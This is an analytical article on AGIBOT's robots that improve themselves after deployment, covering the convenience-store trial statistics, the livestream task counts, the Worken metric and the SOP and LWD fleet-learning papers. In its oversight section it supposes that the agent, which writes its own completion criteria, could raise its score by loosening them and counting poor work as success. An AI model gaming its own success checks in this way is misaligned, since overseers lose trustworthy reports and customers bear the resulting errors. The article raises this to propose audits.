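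Records like these are valuable partly because the earlier training contains so few of them. About nine-tenths of GO-3 Preview's pre-training data comes from first-person recordings of people, according to 网易's *刚刚，机器人学习进入「全链路Scaling」时代* (2026), so the company's robot recordings can make up only a small part. Because people see better than a G2 and have no wrist camera, the model can learn from their recordings how a packet swings on a hook, but hardly what a G2 should do when its head camera can't see the hook.

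AGIBOT hasn't explained how the retraining uses the records. One simple method would be to delete the agent's hints from the recorded input and keep the movements that followed, so that the network learns to produce those movements from the images alone. Researchers similarly train language models to behave as if a long prompt were present when it isn't. With this method, the robot's network would learn from the successful corrections but little from the failures.

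A reinforcement learning method could learn to avoid the straight reach that misses a hidden hook, as well as to copy the approach that finds it. When AGIBOT released its August data set, it described reinforcement learning as using feedback from execution to work out which behaviours advance a task and which states signal risk. 张 reports that on some difficult tasks, continued improvement after deployment gave a result 17.7% better than supervised fine-tuning alone, which trains on examples of the correct movement. This suggests that AGIBOT's training does more than imitate demonstrations, but it is unclear from the result what else the training involves.

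### Following the hook through both routes

Ren gave 物理Ai社 the times and the training cost in this table. The other entries follow from how the two methods work.

| | Harness RSI | Policy RSI |
|---|---|---|
| What changes for the hook | A written rule about using the wrist camera | The weights of the policy that moves the arms |
| When it takes effect | The next day | Usually after a few days; one to two weeks for data from the broadcast |
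| Cost of the change | Almost no training resources | Data preparation and a training run |
| Cost at each later hook | The agent must load and apply the rule | The policy can act without waiting for the agent |
| How to undo it | Edit or delete the rule | Go back to the earlier weights, which also loses the round's other gains |
| Which other robots can use it | Those with a similar agent and a camera they can bring close | Those that run the same policy, most easily with the same kind of body |

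These speeds suggest that Harness RSI accounts for most of the improvement in the store. Policy RSI takes a few days per round, so it would have had time for perhaps one update before the success rate levelled off after the fifth day. This is an inference, because AGIBOT hasn't published how much each contributed.

A written rule takes less work to add than retraining does, but the time spent applying it can add up. In a hypothetical case where the agent needs ten seconds to apply the rule and the robot hangs 200 packets a day, the reasoning alone takes 33 minutes a day. That delay could justify retraining for a common task, but the written rule is probably enough for a hook that the robot encounters twice a week. Retraining removes only the reasoning time, because the robot still has to move its left arm in for a look.

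A mistake is much easier to undo in the rule than in a retrained network. Anyone reading the rule can see that it makes the robot use the wrist camera, and can delete that line if it causes trouble. A retrained network has no such line to delete, and the change that helps with hidden hooks may also change how the robot picks up bottles, so the robot has to be tested on bottles too.

The two routes can also interfere with each other. Once the policy has learned to take a close look by itself, the old rule may cause the agent to request a second, unnecessary one. Someone or some process then has to remove the rule, or at least check that it still helps, but no account of Genie Master mentions such a step. Without one, a robot might after several months have many rules that compensate for weaknesses its policy no longer has.

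Copying a lesson to another robot in the same shop is easier than copying it to a different shop, because shops differ in their hooks, labels, goods and ordering software. Ren told 聂 that expanding beyond one store requires experience that different stores can reuse, and listed adapting to a new store from a few examples among the technical problems still to overcome. The wrist-camera rule looks like a good candidate for reuse because it is general, whereas a rule that two robots should never enter the left aisle together would be useless in a shop with one aisle.

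### What "no human in the loop" leaves out

IT之家 reported that AGIBOT claimed, when it released Genie Master, to have achieved continuous self-improvement with "no human in the loop" (无人在环), and called it the first such demonstration in a real business. "No human in the loop" could mean that nobody gives demonstrations, that nobody repairs the system, or that nobody helps decide what the robot learns.

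Most of the evidence concerns the narrower meanings. According to 聂, the robots in the store trial had to work without human demonstrations or manual debugging on site, including during a night shift with nobody present. 网易 describes the aim as handing part of the engineers' work to the agent. 紫牛新闻 writes that people no longer need to watch the robot all the time. That claim is more modest than AGIBOT's phrase and easier to believe.

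Even so, it would be a considerable change from AGIBOT's earlier method. *Genie Centurion* (Wang, Song et al., 2025) proposed training robots in the real world with "human rewind-and-refine guidance", in which a person takes the robot back to before a failure and improves on what it did. Ren and AGIBOT's co-president Yao Maoqing co-wrote the paper, which was last revised in January 2026. In the hook case, the agent did the part of the work that *Genie Centurion* had assigned to a person.

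People still set the goals. Wang Kuan, who is responsible for deployment solutions in AGIBOT's Genie division, told the October forum that a deployed robot works by itself within agreed task boundaries, and that the customer uses agreed measures such as pace, quality and stability to decide whether to accept the work. 张 reports this about AGIBOT's deployments in general. In the store, the agent can decide that the robot needs practice at hanging packets, but the company chose that task.

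People also changed the robots' behaviour. 新智元 reports, as an amusing detail of the broadcast, that technical staff noticed the fetching robot idling and gave it a timed patrol function. The staff saw a problem, worked out a remedy and changed the harness, which is the job Harness RSI gives to the agent. It isn't clear whether this happened before or during the broadcast. Technical experts were also on site as mentors, although 新智元 doesn't describe what they did.

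The early ordering faults raise the same question. Ren told Nie that a real setting is valuable for exposing problems, solving them and accumulating experience, but didn't say who solved them. Harness RSI doesn't change the existing tool interfaces, so if the fault was in the ordering software, an engineer would have had to repair it, though the agent could perhaps learn to check each order twice.

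The agent judges whether the robot has succeeded, at least in practice sessions. Removing people is riskiest at this step because every later step depends on it. The cleaning robot in the broadcast mistook a customer's food for rubbish and threw it away. According to 新智元, the robot works until it finds no more rubbish on the table, and the table would meet that standard even though the customer's food had been thrown away. If nobody corrected the result, the system could store the episode as a success and later train the policy on it.

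The daily review makes this harder to catch because it also writes the completion criteria. A system that fails to hang packets securely could improve its score by hanging them better or by counting loosely hung packets as successes. There is no evidence that AGIBOT's system has loosened its criteria. A simple safeguard would be to have a person, or a separate model with fixed criteria, mark a random sample of attempts and compare the marks with the agent's.

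It is unknown who, if anyone, approves a stored rule. In Ren's timetable, behaviour changes the day after a summary, which leaves time for either fully automatic approval or review by an engineer. There is more evidence of an organised process for retraining the weights. Ren told 物理Ai社 that the pace depends on the training schedule and how much data has accumulated, and that data from the broadcast is selected, stripped of identifying details and checked for quality. Ren didn't specify whether people or programs carry out these steps, or who decides that a new version is ready for the robots.

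Counting working hours would be more useful than the slogan. 物理Ai社 suggests measuring how much human demonstration, analysis and debugging goes into each new verified ability, for tasks of similar difficulty and quality. If the hook took AGIBOT's engineers half a day under the old routine and ten minutes of supervision under the new one, that would be a large saving even though some human work remained.

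### Checks before an update is kept

AGIBOT has described several kinds of check. One confirms that a packet hangs securely after a single attempt, and another assesses the quality of data from the broadcast used as training material. A clean recording of a successful hang can pass both checks and still contribute to an update that makes the robot worse at something else.

AGIBOT at least has tools for testing the retrained policy itself. 新智元 reports that the company uses its Genie Sim simulator to rehearse and verify work before deployment. According to 钛媒体's *智元发布具身智能作业平台Genie Studio 2.0*, AGIBOT's Genie Studio 2.0 platform, released on 23 October, covers data collection, training, testing and managing robot fleets. AGIBOT probably uses some of these tools before it sends new weights to working robots. But no published account describes the tests that a Policy RSI update must pass, the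 older tasks on which it must not get worse, or the conditions under which the company would go back to the previous version.

AGIBOT has disclosed even less about the written rules. It hasn't said how many successes a rule needs before it enters long-term memory, whether the robot tries it on a few tasks before other robots receive it, or what happens when two rules conflict. The wrist-camera rule would be fairly simple to test. The robot could work through a shelf of hidden and unobstructed hooks with and without the rule, which should be kept only if its benefit on the hidden hooks outweighs the time lost on the unobstructed ones.

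The faster route leaves less time for such tests, because a rule written after the evening rush may reach every robot in the shop by the next morning. New weights take days to prepare, so a few hours of testing would hardly delay them.

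## What was measured in the store

In the Shanghai store where AGIBOT tried out this learning loop, the reported share of workflows that its G2 robot completed rose from 28.6% on the first day to a steady 85.7% after the fifth. 张 lists packing hot food, fetching goods and restocking among the tasks.

That would be a large improvement in a difficult setting. According to 聂, a well-known convenience chain once tried robots as night-time sales staff and gave up because the robots kept dropping and smashing glass bottles wet with condensation and couldn't reliably pick up awkwardly packaged goods. The strength of AGIBOT's evidence depends on how many workflows its robot attempted and what else changed during those days.

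### Two percentages and no count

AGIBOT hasn't published the number of attempts or a complete list of tasks. It isn't clear whether the robot was filling real customers' orders or working through AGIBOT's own list. The rates for the second, third and fourth days are also unpublished, so outsiders can't tell whether the rate rose steadily or all at once. 机器之心's *便利店打工24小时后，智元两名机器人员工「转正」失败* (2026), a technology site's account of the later broadcast, attributes the two rates to "earlier tests" and doesn't state how many days the higher one lasted.

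The 85.7% could be the success rate on first attempts or the rate for whole tasks, including retries. The difference matters because retries alone could produce a similar gain. If a robot completes a job on 28.6% of single tries and never becomes more skilful, letting it try up to six times would raise its success rate to 87% (1 − 0.714⁶), assuming the tries are independent. The shop would still benefit, although the job would take longer and the robot would drop a few packets. Ren Guanghui told Gasgoo that AGIBOT tracked first-attempt success and task success separately during the later broadcast.

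AGIBOT hasn't said who marked the workflows as complete. If the agent did, as it does for practice sessions, any errors it made in marking them affected the result. The company also reports no comparison with a robot that wasn't learning, such as a second one doing the same jobs with its memory switched off.

### What the sevenths suggest

The published rates, 28.6% and 85.7%, match two sevenths and six sevenths rounded to one decimal place. If each rate is a single proportion (successes divided by attempts), the number of attempts must be a multiple of seven if it is below 185. The smallest exception is 53 successes in 185 attempts, which also rounds to 28.6%.

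If the two rates were arbitrary numbers, the chance that both would match fractions with the same denominator, for any denominator up to ten, would be at most about one in 3,500. So AGIBOT's counting probably involved seven or a multiple of seven.

The strength of the evidence depends on which multiple it was. The table shows three possibilities, assuming the same number of attempts on the first day and in the later measurement. The 95% Wilson intervals give the range of true success rates that fit each count reasonably well. The p-value, from Fisher's exact test, is the chance of a difference at least this large if the robot's true success rate hadn't changed.

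| Attempts each time | First day | After the fifth day | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 2 successes (8% to 64%) | 6 successes (49% to 97%) | about 0.10 |
| 14 | 4 successes (12% to 55%) | 12 successes (60% to 96%) | about 0.006 |
| 70 | 20 successes (19% to 40%) | 60 successes (76% to 92%) | below 0.000001 |

With seven attempts each time, a robot that had learned nothing would show a gap this wide about one time in ten. With 14 attempts, that falls to about one time in 160, and with 70, chance is no longer a plausible explanation. These calculations treat the attempts as independent, which favors AGIBOT, because ten attempts at the same badly placed hook provide less information than attempts at ten different hooks.

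Small counts also fit the percentages better than large ones. With 70 attempts, only about one in ten possible success counts gives an exact number of sevenths, so the chance that both rates would do so is about one in 100. With 14 attempts the chance is about one in four, and with seven it is certain. This doesn't rule out 70 attempts, but it makes seven or 14 a better guess, if AGIBOT calculated the rates in this way.

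AGIBOT may have had seven different workflows and counted how many the robot could complete. The robot would then have completed two on the first day and six by the fifth. If it still couldn't complete the last one on later days, the rate would have held steady at 85.7%. A single figure that pooled several later days would also give 85.7% for each of them. A steady rate would be less likely if the robot made seven attempts a day with a true success rate of six in seven. It would then get exactly six right on only 40% of days, and on three days in a row only 6% of the time.

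If AGIBOT did count workflows this way, readers can't tell much from the 85.7% about how often customers get what they ordered. The one failing workflow might be rare or the most common one in the shop, and the robot might complete the other six every time or only most of the time.

The rates could also be averages over several tasks, each with its own number of attempts. The total number of attempts could then be large and needn't be a multiple of seven, though the match with sevenths would again be a coincidence. AGIBOT could settle this by publishing the number of successes and attempts for both rates.

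### What else could have raised the rate

Even if the counts were large and the robot really did complete far more of its jobs, it might not have become much better at most of them.

A single remedy could account for most of the rise, because one weak step lowers the success rate of the whole workflow. If a restocking job has four steps, and the robot succeeds 95% of the time on three of them but only one time in three on the last, hanging the packet, it completes 28.6% of jobs. If the last step becomes fully reliable, it completes 85.7%. These step rates are hypothetical, but AGIBOT reported a similar change. According to 齐, the new tactic for the half-hidden hook raised success on a single attempt from 20% to over 80%. With the other three steps at 95%, that alone would raise the job's success rate from 17% to about 69%. The robot would have learned something, but only one trick. The same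 rise from 28.6% to 85.7% would be much better evidence that the robot learns generally if all four steps had improved equally, from about 73% to 96% each.

Engineers may also have contributed to the improvement by repairing early faults in the ordering software. If AGIBOT counted a workflow as failed whenever the order failed, such repairs would raise the success rate even if the robot had learned nothing. Five of the seven attempts on the first day failed, so a repair that prevented three of those failures would have raised the rate from 29% to 71%. AGIBOT's claim of improvement without human debugging could still be true of the robot's handling of goods, even if someone had repaired the shop's software.

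The mix of tasks may have become easier. A robot with a constant success rate of 90% on fetching jobs and 20% on hook jobs would score 27% on a day when nine-tenths of its jobs were hook jobs, and 83% on a day when nine-tenths were fetching jobs. The mix would have to reverse almost completely to produce the whole rise, which seems unlikely in a shop whose stock and customers change little in a week. A smaller shift could explain part of the gain.

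Practice on the same shelves is the most likely contributor to the improvement. A robot can improve a great deal by learning where one shop keeps its hooks. This helps that shop's owner, since the robot has to work on those shelves anyway, but much of it would be useless in another shop. AGIBOT has not published a first-day rate from a second store for a robot that had already learned in the first. If that rate were 60% instead of 28.6%, most of the improvement would have carried over.

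AGIBOT also chose which result to announce. If it ran the same trial in several stores and published only the best result, the true gain is probably smaller than 57 points. There is no sign that it did, but the announcement doesn't include the number of trials.

The repairs are the hardest of these explanations to rule out, because AGIBOT itself describes faults that an engineer would normally fix. The robot's own changes probably contributed something too, given the reported gain on the hook, but it is unknown how much of the 57 points came from each.

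### The 17.7% gain over supervised fine-tuning

AGIBOT measured a 17.7% gain on some harder tasks over supervised fine-tuning alone. This comparison is between two ways of training the robot, so it comes closer than the store figure to isolating what post-deployment learning adds.

The 17.7% could mean percentage points or a relative gain. If the success rate started at 40%, a gain of 17.7 points would raise it to 57.7%, but a relative gain of 17.7% would raise it to only 47.1%. 张 uses a plain percent sign instead of 百分点, the Chinese word for percentage points, so the literal reading is a relative gain. Reports of product launches often use the two loosely, though, so that reading is only somewhat more likely. Knowing the starting rate would help, because a robot that already succeeded more than 82.3% of the time couldn't gain 17.7 points. The figure also might not refer to success rates,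 but to speed or to a score that combines speed and success.

The 17.7% gain most likely came from Policy RSI, the retraining of the weights. 张 doesn't name the method, but in the same sentence says that AGIBOT can also use deployment records to optimise the action policy. The store result comes just before that sentence, after a description of how Genie Master organises long tasks and checks their results. The two figures therefore probably describe different experiments, so the 17.7% is probably not the part of the store's gain that came from retraining. AGIBOT hasn't said whether the harder tasks were done in the store.

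A fair comparison would require similar amounts of robot data and training for both policies. If one policy learned only from the original demonstrations and the other also learned from thousands of new attempts, some of the second policy's lead would come from having more data. AGIBOT would still have a useful product, because the new data came from the robot's work. But an engineer choosing between post-deployment learning and another week of recording demonstrations would need to know how much each cost for the same gain.

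### Twenty-four hours on camera

The 24-hour broadcast began four days after the forum. According to 机器之心, one of the six G2 robots greeted customers, one fetched goods, one patrolled the shelves, one made coffee, one served hot food and ran the till, and one cleaned tables.

The robots completed 1,730 tasks in total. 界面新闻's *在便利店“打工”的机器人还要接受更多现实考验* (2026) noted that this count is AGIBOT's own. An earlier count, in 东方财富网's *智元6台精灵G2便利店在岗4.5小时 累计完成337项任务* (2026), covers the first four and a half hours. Subtracting the earlier count from the totals gives the middle column below.

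| Task | First 4.5 hours | Remaining 19.5 hours | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greeting and helping customers | 116 | 567 | 683 |
| Fetching and delivering goods | 84 | 285 | 369 |
| Patrolling and restocking shelves | 27 | 250 | 277 |
| Making coffee | 30 | 117 | 147 |
| Cleaning tables | 40 | 88 | 128 |
| Serving breakfast and hot food | 40 | 86 | 126 |
| All tasks | 337 | 1,393 | 1,730 |

Almost 40% of the tasks (683) were greetings, which consist mostly of talking. Gasgoo reports these as 683 customers served, which could suggest that the robots sold something to each of them. At most 1,047 tasks involved handling goods, drinks or rubbish, and probably fewer, because AGIBOT counts patrols together with restocking. Rolling past a full shelf may therefore count the same as hanging a packet on a hidden hook.

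Patrols and restocking also rose from 6 an hour in the first period to about 13 an hour afterwards. Cleaning and hot food both fell by half, and the overall pace barely changed, from 75 tasks an hour to 71. Quiet hours at night may explain the shift, since a robot can patrol a shop with no customers in it. The fetching robot's timed patrol could also have contributed, if staff added it during the broadcast. Either way, the total stayed nearly level partly because one kind of task replaced another, and a similar shift towards easier tasks could raise a success rate.

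AGIBOT invited guests to make the robots' work harder. The guests asked for sugar-free cola from a shelf with two nearly identical kinds, blocked the robots' path with boxes and their own bodies, and shook a box while a robot was picking up hot food. 机器之心 reports that the robots fetched the right drink, went around the obstacles and adjusted their grip. 新智元 describes another test in which a visitor moved packs of chewing gum to the wrong places and the shelf robot returned them to the right ones. These are good tests because the guests chose the disturbances on the spot, but nobody has published how many tests there were or how many the robots failed.

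The robots made several visible mistakes. The cleaning robot threw away a customer's food. The fetching robot handed over a bottle of cola too roughly. Ren said on the broadcast that opening cabinet doors was its hardest task. Gasgoo reported that the hot-food robot occasionally dropped corn cobs. TechSpot reported that during the night, the cleaning robot found a full rubbish bin, left its planned route and ran out of the shop.

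Those mistakes had different consequences. If a robot drops a corn cob, the shop loses one item of food. A robot that leaves the building is a safety problem for people outside, and one that throws away a customer's lunch harms the customer. A single success rate would not show these differences, because it would count each mistake as one failure at most.

### Four of six "passed"

At the end, AGIBOT announced that four of the six robots had passed their "probation" and that the cleaner and the shelf robot had not. The broadcast's host, playing a personnel director, oversaw the probation. 新智元 lists four criteria: time on duty, number of services, performance across four shifts, and customer approval. 机器之心 adds task success, response time and the handling of unexpected events. Neither outlet gives the robots' scores, the pass mark or the weight of each criterion.

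The results are hard to explain from the task counts. The judges failed the shelf robot for lacking initiative and not keeping up with the shop, although Gasgoo credits it with 277 tasks. That is more than twice as many as the hot-food robot, which passed despite the dropped corn. The judges may have had good reasons, since a patrol is easier than serving a meal. But "four of six passed" is the judges' verdict in AGIBOT's own show, and it would be a mistake to treat it as a 67% success rate.

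The four shifts also covered less than the whole day. By 新智元's times, they add up to 13 hours and 20 minutes. The night shift, from 22:00 to 06:55 with no human manager present, makes up two-thirds of that, and the rushes around lunch and in the evening together lasted under two and a half hours. An average over all four shifts would therefore mostly reflect how well the robots work unattended for a long time, rather than whether they can keep up during a rush.

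### Why the task count gives no success rate

The broadcast neither confirms nor contradicts the earlier 85.7% success rate, because AGIBOT has not published how many attempts or failures there were. The robots completed 1,730 tasks, which would mean about 290 failures at a success rate of 85.7% and about 4,300 at 28.6%. The second number is implausible because viewers would have noticed a failure every 20 seconds, but the task count alone doesn't rule it out.

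AGIBOT probably has the missing data. Ren told Gasgoo that, besides the two kinds of success rate, the company tracked response time, delays, acceptable deliveries per unit of time, how often people took over, how long the robots took to recover from problems, and the share of time the system was available. The takeover data would be especially useful. A robot that completes 50 orders and needs help with two is much closer to working alone than one that needs help with 20, but both would add 50 to the order total.

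The coverage contains only scattered remarks about how much help the robots had. Vending Times, citing the trade site Humanoids Daily, noted that the broadcast doesn't show that each robot could work without interruption or human assistance. TechSpot pointed out that nobody had specified whether the robots needed charging breaks or maintenance. A record of interventions should cover incidents like the cleaning robot's trip out of the shop. No account specifies whether the robot found its own way back, which would be an impressive recovery, or someone fetched it.

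AGIBOT published more about an earlier broadcast. In June, G2 robots worked for six days at Longcheer's tablet factory in Nanchang, and AGIBOT reported 17,625 operations and a success rate of 99.99%, according to 紫牛新闻's *机器人工厂实地打工！智元精灵G2六天全透明直播产线作业成功率99.99%* (2026). Those figures imply one or two failures. However, it is unclear what counts as an operation, because 齐 gives 17,625 as the number of devices and 64,828 as the number of operations. With the larger count, 99.99% would mean between four and nine failures.

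The comparison with the store is unfair in one respect, because an attempt is easier to define at a test station, where the same tablet appears in nearly the same position thousands of times. In the store, a customer may cancel an order while the robot is reaching for the item, and someone has to decide whether that counts as a failure. A success rate would still be just as useful there, and AGIBOT could publish its rule for these cases together with the number of cancelled orders.

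### Effective intelligent working hours

On the day it presented GO-3 Preview, AGIBOT also proposed a unit for the useful work that robots do. The company calls it Worken, or 有效智能工时 in Chinese, roughly "effective intelligent working hours". In its English press release, AGIBOT (2026) describes it as "a proposed framework". 齐 gives the formula:

Worken = active robots × autonomous working hours × output ratio

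Robots that are broken, offline or under maintenance don't count as active. Time under remote control doesn't count as autonomous, so it adds no Worken. The output ratio compares the robot's acceptable output per hour with that of a standard human worker, whose ratio is 1.0. A robot that works by itself for 20 hours at half a worker's pace earns 10 Worken.

Worken would be more informative to a shop owner than a task count, because a robot can't raise it by being switched on all night with nothing to do, or by failing quickly and often. But the formula can give the wrong total when robots differ. Suppose one robot works 20 hours at a ratio of 1.0 and another works 4 hours at 0.2. Together they produce 20.8 Worken. Multiplying the number of robots (2) by their average hours (12) and the simple average of their ratios (0.6) gives only 14.4. To get the right total, AGIBOT would have to calculate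 Worken for each robot and add the results, or weight the ratios by hours.

The output ratio is the hardest part to define. The coffee robot made 147 cups in 24 hours. If a standard worker can make 20 cups an hour, that is a little over seven hours of human work, and the robot's ratio is about 0.3. But if customers ordered only 147 coffees, a human barista wouldn't have made any more, and the ratio could be 1.0. The result changes by a factor of about three depending on whether the robot is compared with what a worker could make or what a worker would make with the same orders. It is unclear what would count as acceptable output for the greeter.

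Worken also leaves out some costs. The cleaner presumably earns nothing for a discarded lunch, but the formula doesn't subtract the price of the lunch or count the hours of the people who maintain the robots. Wang Chuang, a partner at AGIBOT, told the launch audience that one person now looks after ten robots, up from one at first, and that the company is aiming for thirty, according to 齐. At ten to one, the six robots in the store would still take up more than half of one person's time whenever they were on duty. These omissions will matter commercially because AGIBOT wants to charge customers by the Worken, which gives it a reason to define the unit generously.

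AGIBOT doesn't appear to have reported the store's results in Worken, its own unit. At the launch, the company showed a live display of the hours earned by robots at the Longcheer factory, a Shangri-La hotel and a Chimelong amusement park. 聂 explains that in the store, Worken would measure how many acceptable deliveries the robots made and how much autonomous working time they took, but gives no value. Only the available time can be calculated, which is 144 robot-hours for six robots over 24 hours. To produce a Worken figure, AGIBOT would have to subtract the time lost to charging, repairs and remote control, and publish an output ratio for each of the six jobs.

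## AGIBOT's experiments with fleets of learning robots

AGIBOT has published little about how it measured success in the store. Its researchers have published much more about three experiments in which fleets of robots learned from their own attempts. The papers date from January, April and October 2026 and cover fleets of 10, 16 and up to 96 robots. In each experiment, robots working on the same task shared one policy, sent recordings of their attempts to a central computer, and received new weights while they worked. Researchers chose the tasks and scored the attempts, which makes the results easier to interpret than those from the store.

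### Ten robots, three hours

*SOP* (Pan, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called Scalable Online Post-training. Each robot attempts its task with the latest policy it has received and uploads the recording when the attempt ends. A cloud program called the learner mixes the new recordings with older human demonstrations and adjusts the policy's weights. It publishes a new version every 25 training steps, and the robots load it between attempts, so the policy never changes during an attempt.

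The learner gives each task an equal share of the training, so that folding laundry doesn't take up training needed for stocking shelves. Within a task, it uses more of the new recordings when the policy's recent errors on them are large, but always keeps them between 20% and 80% of that task's training.

SOP only transfers recordings and weights, so it needs a separate learning algorithm. Pan and colleagues tried two. In HG-DAgger, a person watches the robot and takes over when it is about to fail, and the policy learns to copy the correction. RECAP, a reinforcement learning method from Physical Intelligence, estimates which recorded actions turned out better than expected and trains the policy to favour them.

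The main experiment used ten of AGIBOT's two-armed G1 robots for three hours. Four restocked groceries, three folded laundry and three assembled cardboard boxes. They started from the same company's π0.5, which the team had already trained on 160 hours of recordings of these tasks. With HG-DAgger, the resulting policy succeeded in 94% of 200 attempts at restocking, 96% of 50 at folding laundry and 98% of 50 at assembling boxes. HG-DAgger and RECAP both did better inside SOP than on their own, and the robots typically made about twice as many attempts per hour. RECAP on its own had success rates of 80% when restocking an open cooler and 75% with a freezer.

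The restocking result partly reflects practice on familiar goods, because about 70% of the test objects also came up during a typical training session. The endurance result is more convincing. The trained robots folded laundry and assembled boxes for more than 36 hours without getting worse, and AGIBOT's summary of the work, *SOP* (2026), adds that they needed no human intervention.

Pan and colleagues compared learning at work with recording more demonstrations, using a model trained on half of the original data. Another 80 hours of demonstrations raised its success rate from 57.6% to 61.2%, while three hours of SOP raised it from 57.1% to 80.0%. If four robots took part, as in the team's other restocking tests, those three hours gave 12 robot-hours of new experience. SOP also took up the time of the people who stood by to correct the robots, but its advantage is still large. It didn't make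 pre-training unnecessary, since models with more pre-training also reached higher final success rates.

### What three extra robots added

Pan and colleagues then repeated the restocking experiment with one, two and four robots. After three hours, the success rates were 80.5%, 88.7% and 92.5%. The fleets first reached 80% after 174, 127 and 72 minutes.

This speed-up fell short of the approximately linear one the paper describes. A linear speed-up with four robots would have cut the time to reach 80% from 174 minutes to about 43. The four robots took about 72 minutes, or 287 minutes of combined robot time. They were still faster than one robot, but each contributed less per minute than the single robot did.

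It is also unclear how much of the gain came from variety among robots and workstations. Pan and colleagues suggest that a policy trained on one robot learns the quirks of that robot and its workstation. AGIBOT writes that the three fleets transmitted the same total amount of data, which would support this explanation. But the paper describes a fixed time limit, under which four robots would normally collect about four times as much data as one.

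### How a failed attempt lowers the value of an action

HG-DAgger can't learn much from a robot that drops a packet while nobody is there to correct it. In *Learning while Deploying*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) use reinforcement learning to get past this limit. Their method, LWD, runs on a fleet system like SOP's but learns from successes, failures and human corrections.

It is hard to work out which action caused a failure, because the recording has only one label, success or failure, for several minutes of movement. AGIBOT's *Learning while Deploying* (2026), a summary for general readers, gives the example of brewing tea, where a failure near the end may come from a poor grasp minutes earlier.

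LWD therefore trains a critic, a network that estimates the value Q(s, a) of making movement a in situation s. The situation consists of what the robot senses and the instruction it has received. The movement is a run of H = 30 commands, which lasts one second. After each recorded movement, the critic gets a target value:

y = r + γ^H × Quant_τ[V(s′)]

The reward r is 1 if the task ends successfully during that second and 0 otherwise. The situation after the movement is s′, and V(s′) is the distribution of the values that the critic gives to recorded movements from there. Quant_τ picks a point in that distribution, so that τ = 0.5 gives the median and a higher τ gives a more optimistic estimate. The discount γ, set at 0.9999 per command, makes a distant success worth less than a near one. Training adjusts the critic to reduce the squared error:

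(Q(s, a) − y)²

A second network learns the distribution V by reducing

−log p(Q̄(s, a) | s)

where p is the probability that V gives to a value in situation s, and Q̄ is a slowly changing copy of the critic that keeps the targets steady.

Nothing follows the last movement of an attempt, so its target is 1 if the attempt succeeded and 0 if it failed. Over many rounds of training, these values spread backwards to earlier movements. For long tasks, the first stage of training looks ten movements ahead at a time, because one-second steps would spread the values too slowly.

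In an example with invented values, the critic rates a straight reach for the half-hidden hook at 0.60. The robot tries it, misses and drops the snack packet on the floor, so r = 0. The recordings contain ten movements from similar situations. Eight have a value of 0.10, and the two that began a successful recovery have a value of 0.40. With τ = 0.6, the quantile is 0.10 and the target is 0.997 × 0.10, or about 0.10. If the update moves the value of the straight reach a tenth of the way to the target, it falls from 0.60 to 0.55. Further failures would lower it towards 0.10.

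With τ = 0.9, the quantile would be 0.40, and the same failure would lower the value only to 0.58. LWD can thus treat a miss that the robot can recover from as less serious than one that ruins the job. It chooses τ separately for each situation:

τ = τ_base − α × h(s′)

Here h(s′) measures how spread out the distribution is, from 0 to 1, and α is 0.3. The starting point τ_base is 0.6 in the first stage of training and 0.9 once the robots are at work. The formula makes the method more conservative where uncertainty is greater, and fixed limits keep τ within a set range.

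### From values to movements

A lower value changes what the robot does only when training also changes the policy. LWD aims for a new policy π* of this form:

π*(a | s) ∝ π_β(a | s) × exp(Q(s, a) / λ)

π_β is the policy the team started with, and π_β(a | s) is its probability of choosing movement a in situation s. The sign ∝ means that the results are rescaled to add up to one. The number λ controls how strongly the values can change the original habits.

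Suppose the original policy reaches straight for the hook 80% of the time and takes a close look first 20% of the time, and the critic values the close look at 0.80. Lowering the value of the straight reach from 0.60 to 0.10 would reduce its share from 60% to 11% with λ = 0.2, but only from 78% to 74% with λ = 2, the setting Wang and colleagues used. A five-minute task contains 300 such movements, so even small changes can add up.

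The policy produces each movement by starting from random noise and refining it in several steps. Sending the critic's signal back through all of those steps is slow and unstable, so LWD uses a technique called Q-learning with adjoint matching, which turns the signal into a separate small correction for each step.

Human corrections go through the same calculation as the robot's own movements, so if a person takes over and the task succeeds, the person's movements gain value. But if someone always rescues the packet after a bad reach, the reach is usually followed by success, and the critic may rate it highly. Wang and colleagues look only one movement ahead while the robots are at work, partly because longer stretches are more likely to mix the robot's behaviour with a person's. This limits the problem but doesn't remove it, because the value of the rescue still passes back to the bad reach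 one step at a time.

### Sixteen robots and eight tasks

Wang and colleagues trained a single policy, again based on π0.5, for eight tasks. Four involved restocking groceries. The other four, which typically took three to five minutes each, were brewing tea, making fruit juice, mixing a cocktail and packing shoes.

Before the robots started work, LWD trained on 652.5 hours of recordings: 336.6 hours of demonstrations, 88.8 hours of successful rollouts, 39.2 hours of failed ones, and 187.9 hours of "play", in which people deliberately explored how the tasks could go wrong. Then 16 G1 robots worked for four hours and collected about 60 robot-hours of new experience. The learner sent out new weights every 50 training steps.

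The table gives average scores, where 1 is perfect. The first row is the starting policy, which had learned only from demonstrations.

| Method | Grocery tasks | Long tasks | All eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.76 |
| RECAP | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| HG-DAgger | 0.96 | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| LWD before going to work | 0.97 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| LWD after four hours at work | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.95 |

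The last two rows are the best evidence that the robots learned from deployment, because the method stayed the same and only new experience was added. Nearly all of the gain came on the long tasks, where there was more room to improve. These tasks also took about 24 seconds less on average than with the starting policy. The discount may have helped, since a guaranteed success five minutes away has a value of only 0.41 and quicker routes have higher values.

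LWD's lead over the other methods is harder to interpret because some of it may come from having more data. RECAP and HG-DAgger also had at least 60 robot-hours of new experience, but neither used the play recordings. Comparing two versions of LWD avoids this problem. When the team replaced LWD's distribution of values with a single estimate, its final score on the long tasks fell from 0.91 to 0.78.

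The paper calls the overall 0.95 a success rate, but in the long tasks each step earns 1 point for a clean success, 0.5 for a success with a small flaw or one retry, and 0 for a failure. If all the lost points came from failures, and these were independent, a robot averaging 0.91 would finish a seven-step job only about 52% of the time. The true rate is probably higher, because some of the lost points came from flaws and retries. These step-based scores still can't be compared with the store's 85.7%, which counts whole workflows.

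### Why AGIBOT keeps the failures

AGIBOT released the reinforcement learning instalment of AGIBOT WORLD 2026 in China on 31 August 2026 and gave its size the next day. The set contains 11,430 recorded attempts at 14 tasks. Of these, 1,024 are successful rollouts, 1,369 are failed rollouts, and 9,037 are either demonstrations or attempts that a person corrected. The failures outnumber the successes, but this is weak evidence of how good the policy was, because AGIBOT may have selected which rollouts to include.

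People or software also labeled 98,159 task stages, 26,493 disturbances, 5,795 errors and 10,684 human interventions within the attempts. The interventions outnumber the demonstrations and corrected attempts combined, so people must often have stepped in more than once during an attempt.

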